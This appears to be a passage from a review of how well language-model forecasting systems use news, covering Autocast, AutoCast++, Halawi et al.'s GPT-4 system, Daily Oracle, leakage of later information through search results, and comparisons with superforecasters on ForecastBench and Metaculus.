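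Both models also miss articles published before the question opened, because the system searched only for news from the days when the question was open. For a question about a long-running dispute, the most useful article may be older.

### What the closing date could hide

The most important limit on interpreting the results is that models could use articles published right up to the day a question closed or resolved, when the news may have all but settled the answer. Yan and colleagues give an example from the period before the test set. The question, open from 5 July to 30 November 2019, was how many Atlantic hurricanes of Category 4 or above would occur in that time. Their system found an article from 29 November, one day before the question closed, that reviewed the season and named two Category 5 storms, Dorian and Lorenzo. The correct answer was two, so a model could answer correctly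 just by reading the article.

The overall scores mix questions like this with real forecasts, so the table doesn't show whether a system gained its 8 points mostly from the last few days before closing. The crowd's 92.4% comes from the final forecast before closing, so it doesn't mean that people could foresee these events months ahead with that accuracy.

Zou and colleagues found that on questions open for at least two months, the accuracy of the crowd and of the two largest FiD Temporal models combined rose steadily as the resolution date approached. They suggest this was because more relevant news became available. This fits the hurricane example, but it doesn't show how much an article helps when the outcome is still 60 days away. To measure that, they would have had to cut off the news a fixed time before the outcome and compare the models with and without the news.

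The test also leaves out Autocast's questions about outcomes decades away, because nobody can score them yet. Every test question had an answer by mid-2022. Selecting questions this way can give away answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out that if a question asks whether something will happen before 2036 and already has an answer, the answer is probably yes. They found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one later dataset and at least 10% in another. Autocast's selection rule allows the same flaw. The training questions were selected the same way, so a model could learn the pattern even without articles.

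### The same questions with newer models

T5 and GPT-2 were already old in 2022, and both are tiny by current standards. Their age helped in one way, because T5's training text ended before 2020 and so couldn't contain the outcomes. Current models have trained on text from long after Autocast's questions closed. The archive still keeps later articles out, but it can't remove what a model learned in training.

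Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, put 1,942 true-or-false questions from Autocast to three newer models anyway. They used date-filtered web searches instead of Autocast's archive. In a third condition, software traced each claim in the model's reasoning to the date when it became public and removed those that were too recent. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

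| Model | No search | With search | With search, later information removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.195 | 0.146 | 0.161 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.132 | 0.122 | 0.126 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.161 | 0.158 | 0.161 |

Search clearly helped Qwen, although removing the later information eliminated nearly a third of its gain. Search made almost no difference to the other two models. That is weak evidence that news doesn't help modern forecasters, because a model that has memorized an outcome can answer without articles about what led up to it.

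New questions avoid this problem. According to a comment under *Paper: Forecasting world events with neural nets*, an online post that introduced Autocast, Metaculus users then expected AI to come close to human level on these questions in 2026. That was about right for current tournament questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. In a Metaculus contest described in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

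## Later forecasting systems and how far ahead news helps

In 2022, the best Autocast system scored 42 points below the human crowd. By the summer of 2026, the best forecasting bots roughly matched professional forecasters on new questions. Better language models probably explain much of the improvement, but developers also changed how their systems choose news articles, read them and turn them into a probability.

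### Better articles for the same reader

AutoCast++, the system that Yan and colleagues built in 2023, keeps Fusion-in-Decoder as its reader and changes what the reader receives. BM25 first finds 50 articles. An OpenAI model then rates each article's relevance to the question from 0 to 4 several times, and the software averages the ratings and divides by 4. It multiplies the result by a recency score:

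article score = relevance × recency

Yan and colleagues based the recency score on how fast the tournament crowd's accuracy rose at each stage while a question was open. It tended to rise faster as the closing date approached, so later articles get more weight. If an article from the middle of the period has a relevance of 1.0 and a recency of 0.4, and a late article has 0.75 and 0.8, multiplying the scores ranks the late one higher, with 0.60 against 0.40. The OpenAI model summarises the ten best articles, and the reader works from the summaries.

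These are the results for the smallest model, with 0.2 billion weights:

| What the model received | True or false | Multiple choice | Numerical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No articles (T5) | 61.3% | 24.0% | 20.5% |
| Ten articles, original ranking | 62.1% | 29.6% | 23.2% |
| Ten articles, reranked by relevance | 64.7% | 39.8% | 21.2% |
| Ten articles, reranked by relevance and recency | 65.8% | 42.4% | 20.2% |
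| Ten summaries, original ranking | 65.7% | 42.3% | 19.8% |
| All changes together | 66.7% | 43.8% | 19.8% |

Reranking alone brought most of the improvement, as did summarising alone. Considering recency as well as relevance raised multiple-choice accuracy by 2.6 points, or about five of the 176 questions, which could be due to chance.

On Autocast's combined score, the full system reached 45.4 with the smallest model and 46.1 with one 14 times larger. Without articles, T5 scored 32.4 and 32.5 at those sizes. The news added about 13 points at either size, whereas in the original experiments it had added 1 point for the smallest model and 8 for the largest. Small models can evidently use news if it is selected well. On numerical questions, however, the smallest model's error still fell by less than a point when it was given articles.

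The ranking favours articles from just before the closing date, when the outcome may be nearly settled, so some of the gain may not come from better forecasting.

### A model that argues with itself

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, replaced the specially trained reader with GPT-4, which writes out its reasoning before it gives a probability. Their system works in five steps:

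1. A language model splits the question into sub-questions and writes search queries. For an election, these might cover campaign finances and the economy as well as the polls.
2. Two news services, NewsCatcher and Google News, return articles.
3. GPT-3.5 reads the title and first 250 words of each article, rates its relevance from 1 to 6, and the software drops those with low ratings.
4. GPT-3.5 summarises the rest, and the system passes on the 15 most relevant summaries.
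5. GPT-4 restates the question, argues for and against the event, weighs the arguments, and checks its estimate against how often such events happen.

The system collects six forecasts, three from GPT-4 and three from a version with further training, and combines them with an average that limits the effect of extreme values. The researchers trained that version on written reasoning that had led to better forecasts than the crowd's. They left out any forecast more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's, because training on bold forecasts that happened to succeed could make the model overconfident.

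They scored forecasts with the Brier score, the squared error introduced earlier, where lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Exaggerating a forecast makes the average score worse. If an event really has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average, while a forecast of 100% scores 0.30.

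The test set had 914 yes-or-no questions that opened after 1 June 2023, later than the models' training cutoffs:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | |
| GPT-4, no news | 0.206 | 66.6% |
| GPT-4 with news | 0.186 | 70.6% |
| Full system | 0.179 | 71.5% |
| Human crowd | 0.149 | 77.0% |

News lowered the Brier score by 0.020. This was about three-quarters of the full system's improvement over GPT-4 without news, and it closed a third of the gap between GPT-4 and the crowd. Accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. On questions about events that have already happened, search has added 17 to 75 points for most systems, because an article can contain the answer.

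Halawi and colleagues averaged GPT-4's forecasts with the crowd's, giving the crowd four times the weight. The combination scored 0.150 when GPT-4 had no news and 0.148 when it did, where lower is better. The crowd alone scored 0.149. It had read the news too, so GPT-4's reading of the articles added very little to what the crowd already knew. Using the full system's forecasts instead lowered the combined score slightly, to 0.146.

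The system did better when it had at least five relevant articles, scoring 0.175, but the crowd also did better on those forecasts, scoring 0.142. The extra news may have helped the system, or widely reported events may be easier to predict.

### Questions from each day's news

Tournament questions are few and cover what forecasters find interesting. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) built Daily Oracle, which turns each day's articles into questions that someone could have asked the day before. Language models write the questions and the wrong options, and filter out unsuitable questions. The experiments used 31,510 questions about news from January 2020 to December 2024.

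Without articles, all eight models became less accurate on later events. These are the results for four of them on multiple-choice questions with four options:

| Model and training cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, April 2024 | 76.9% | 77.7% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4, April 2023 | 70.6% | 70.6% | 66.8% | 56.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, March 2023 | 52.4% | 54.2% | 50.7% | 47.9% | 47.0% |
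| GPT-3.5, September 2021 | 50.3% | 50.4% | 44.4% | 41.5% | 43.1% |

The early columns don't measure forecasting, because these models had trained on text from after the events. Much of the fall in accuracy comes from the answers no longer being in the training data. GPT-3.5's results support this explanation, since its accuracy fell 6 points between 2021 and 2022, just after its cutoff, but was about the same in 2024 as in 2022. Once the outcomes are missing from a model's training data, another year may reduce its accuracy only slightly on questions like these.

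Dai and colleagues then gave the models five articles found with BM25 and varied the latest date an article could have. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, answered true-or-false questions more accurately as that date moved closer to the outcome. For questions just past the end of the archive, it was less accurate than a system with access to articles up to the day before the outcome. Llama-3-8B sometimes did worse with an archive that ended before its training cutoff than with no articles, but it improved clearly when the archive extended well beyond the cutoff. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better without articles, perhaps because many of the outcomes were already in its training data and the articles interfered with its recall.

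News from two months earlier could be enough for a model to answer correctly. One question was how Uber and Lyft would respond if new pay rules for drivers became law in Minnesota by May 2024. Without articles, Mixtral guessed that they would reduce their services. With articles from before March 2024, including a report from the previous year that Uber had threatened to cut most of its service there, it correctly answered that they would plan to leave.

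Part of Mixtral's gain comes from refusing fewer questions rather than from predicting better. The researchers counted a refusal as a wrong answer, and Mixtral refused 14% to 28% of questions without articles but 3% to 15% with them. A model that stops refusing will get some of those questions right by guessing.

When given the article that contained the answer, most models approached 90% accuracy, but accuracy still declined for later events. Dai and colleagues attribute the decline to outdated knowledge of language and the world, and conclude that retrieval can't replace further training. They may be right, but the decline could also occur because a model can supplement the article with what it remembers about older events, but not about events after its training cutoff.

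Paleka and colleagues doubt that many of these questions test forecasting. They judge that over 90% are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, such as whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Even weak classifiers could score above 80% on the yes-or-no questions by exploiting patterns in them. Dai and colleagues also had four people review 60 questions, and their agreement on whether earlier news could already have settled a question was barely better than chance.

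### How the future gets into old search results

Halawi and colleagues limited their searches by publication date, but this can still let in information from after the cutoff. If that happened here, the true benefit of news is smaller than 0.020. El Lahib and colleagues found major clues from after the cutoff for 71% of questions with Google and 81% with DuckDuckGo. The search results directly revealed the answer for 41% of questions with Google and 55% with DuckDuckGo.

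Owners keep updating some pages under their original date, as with the missile database described earlier. Material outside the main article can also reveal later events. A 2016 article on missiles carried a list of related stories, one of which reported a North Korean launch in December 2023. Other pages have wrong dates. One labelled as last updated in 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Omissions can also reveal an outcome. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that runs to 2025 and lists no war shows that none had started by 2024.

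Leakage is more common for older questions because pages have had longer to change. In Google searches, 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

Paleka and colleagues point out that a test can still make a system look too accurate after every page that mentions later events has been removed. Suppose a newspaper reported in March that a merger would probably succeed, then rewrote the article after the merger collapsed. The filter discards the rewritten page, but a forecaster in March would have read the original and might have believed it.

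Search rankings can also leak information about later events. A search limited to pages from 2018 still uses today's algorithm, which may have learned from later events which pages matter. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with the results limited to dates before December 2018. Wuhan is a city of millions, but pages about its Institute of Virology, which became famous during the pandemic, ranked near the top. Even if every page is old, a model could infer from the selection what is about to become important. The researchers think later events likely influenced the ranking, but they couldn't see what Google would have returned in 2018.

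Finally, the language model may contain information from after its official training cutoff. GPT-4o normally answered that it had no information about any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When a prompt told it that its cutoff was November 2023, a month later than the official date, it gave the correct day of their November meeting. This may have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. It is safer to use only questions about events after the model's release.

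### Frozen archives and live questions

A frozen archive stores each article as it stood when the crawler collected it. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes models that learn to forecast from such an archive, Common Crawl's monthly news files. A language model writes up to three short-answer forecasting questions from each dated article. Leakage is especially harmful in training, because a model that often finds the outcome in its input can learn to look for it instead of weighing the evidence. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains search agents to forecast, and its software blocks any article dated after the forecast date.

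The archive also needs a ranking method that uses no information from after the forecast date. El Lahib and colleagues describe a system from the company FutureSearch that stores old copies of pages but ranks them with live Google results, so the ranking could still leak later information. Paleka and colleagues suggest simple keyword scoring or an older dense retriever, and accept that either may find worse articles. Even a keyword method such as BM25 should count words only in articles published by the forecast date, because it gives rarer words more weight, and "Wuhan" was much rarer in English-language news before 2020.

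Small leaks matter when scores are close. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a system called AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on past questions, against 0.111 for the median of a group of expert forecasters (lower is better). Leaks affected 1.65% of its search results. If they had revealed the answers to just 3% of the questions and reduced the error on those from 0.11 to zero, they would account for the whole 0.003 lead. The system's live test covered only 64 questions, too few to tell whether it was more accurate than the market.

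Live tests avoid these problems by asking about events that haven't happened yet, so no web page can reveal the outcome. El Lahib and colleagues give ForecastBench and FutureX as examples. However, a system in a live test can still copy human forecasts from the web, which makes matching human forecasters less impressive.

### Models against superforecasters

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced the main live comparison with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Its questions come partly from prediction markets and partly from databases of prices, economic statistics and conflicts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported the standings as of October 2025 in *How well can large language models predict the future?* The best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, behind the superforecasters' 0.081. The institute projected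 that models would catch up in late 2026.

They did so a little early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked first, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system writes sub-questions and queries, retrieves news, filters it by relevance and recency, and combines forecasts from several models. Its design is much like that of Halawi and colleagues' system, but with newer models.

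The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024, and the institute estimates statistically how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that people who stopped forecasting two years ago can't be said to have lost. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute also lists the age of the human forecasts as a weakness and planned a new round for the fall of 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that AI does best on the database questions. On market questions, superforecasters still led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 in April 2026 (higher is better), but by July Cassi had passed them on those too.

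The market questions are a poor test of how well a system uses news, because forecasters receive the current market price with the question. Traders read the news, so a system can score well by copying the price without finding any articles. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether any forecaster improved on that price. By 11 August, 527 forecasters had taken part. Of those with enough settled questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it after correction for multiple tests.

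Metaculus has bots and professionals forecast at the same time and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Its bot team trailed the professionals by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The spring gap could be due to chance, as could the summer gap of 0.26. Metaculus also runs its own bots, which use different models with the same prompt. The 12 best of these in the spring all received news summaries from a service called AskNews. Their ranking therefore compares how well the models used similar news and doesn't show how they would have done without it.

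Alexander (2026) concludes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional questions. The open problem is how quickly this success fades on other kinds, such as conditional questions about how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. These results are strong evidence that systems with access to news can forecast well, but they don't measure how much of that skill comes from the news.

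### Gains at different distances

A simple model shows why news should become less useful as the forecast horizon (the time until the outcome) gets longer. Suppose today's report gives a candidate a 4-point lead, and the lead drifts at random by about half a point a day. After T days, the typical drift is 0.5 × √T points. If the model makes the best possible use of the report, its forecast p has an average Brier score of p × (1 − p):

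| Days to the election | Typical drift | Chance that the leader wins | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 points | 98% | 0.02 |
| 64 | 4 points | 84% | 0.13 |
| 256 | 8 points | 69% | 0.21 |

Without the report, the forecast would be 50% and the score 0.25. The same article improves the score by 0.23 at 16 days but by only 0.04 at 256 days. Other facts stay useful for longer. Uber's threat to cut its service still helped almost a year later because it showed how the company tends to behave.

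The tests that compare forecasts with and without news fit this picture loosely:

| Test | Latest news available | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastQA, larger BERT model | Before the month of the report | 57.6% correct | 60.1% correct |
| Autocast, smallest AutoCast++ model | Day the question closed or resolved | Score 32.4 | Score 45.4 |
| Halawi and colleagues, GPT-4 | Up to five dates while the question was open | Brier 0.206 | Brier 0.186 |
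| El Lahib and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B | Day the question opened | Brier 0.244 | Brier 0.242 |

In the last test, pages from before the question opened brought almost no benefit, whereas GPT-4's gain came from articles published after the question opened. The tests used different models and questions, so they don't establish that only new developments help. GPT-OSS-120B also received an average of 73.5 pages per question, many of which may have distracted it. The 93 questions were unusual too, because El Lahib and colleagues chose them for having at least one page that leaked the answer.

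The best evidence within one study comes from Halawi and colleagues, who made up to five forecasts per question. The date of forecast number k was

opening date + (days the question is open − 1)^(k/5)

For a question open for 70 days, roughly the average, this gives days 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69. They spaced the dates up to the planned closing date because many questions end early when the event happens, so using the actual end date would have given the model a clue to the outcome.

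On the first three dates, the system's Brier score was 0.186 and the crowd's was 0.162. Over all the dates, the scores were 0.179 and 0.149. Both improved as the outcome approached, but the crowd improved about twice as much. Halawi and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model hedge even when the evidence is decisive. The improvement may come from the passage of time as well as from later news. If a law must pass by Friday and hasn't passed by Thursday, its chance has fallen even without any news coverage.

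Separating these effects would require comparing GPT-4 with and without news on each of the five dates, but the researchers report the 0.020 gain only as an average over all five. Zou and colleagues' Autocast results have the same limitation. Dai and colleagues vary the date on which the archive ends, but for events before the cutoff, their results also reflect outcomes the model remembers.

There is even less evidence about longer-range forecasts. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) describes forecasts that were based on about 45,000 news articles and checked roughly 240 days later. Their Brier score was 0.186, 19% better than that of a widely available AI system. That is respectable for eight months ahead, but the comparison is with a different system rather than the same one without articles. The system also drew its questions from trends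 it had found in the news, some of which may have been easy to predict.

Live tests will take time to fill the gap. ForecastBench adds a system to its main ranking 50 days after the system submits forecasts, and Metaculus's spring questions were all about events between January and May. A live test of forecasts five years ahead would take five years, and developers would have replaced the tested models long before it ended.
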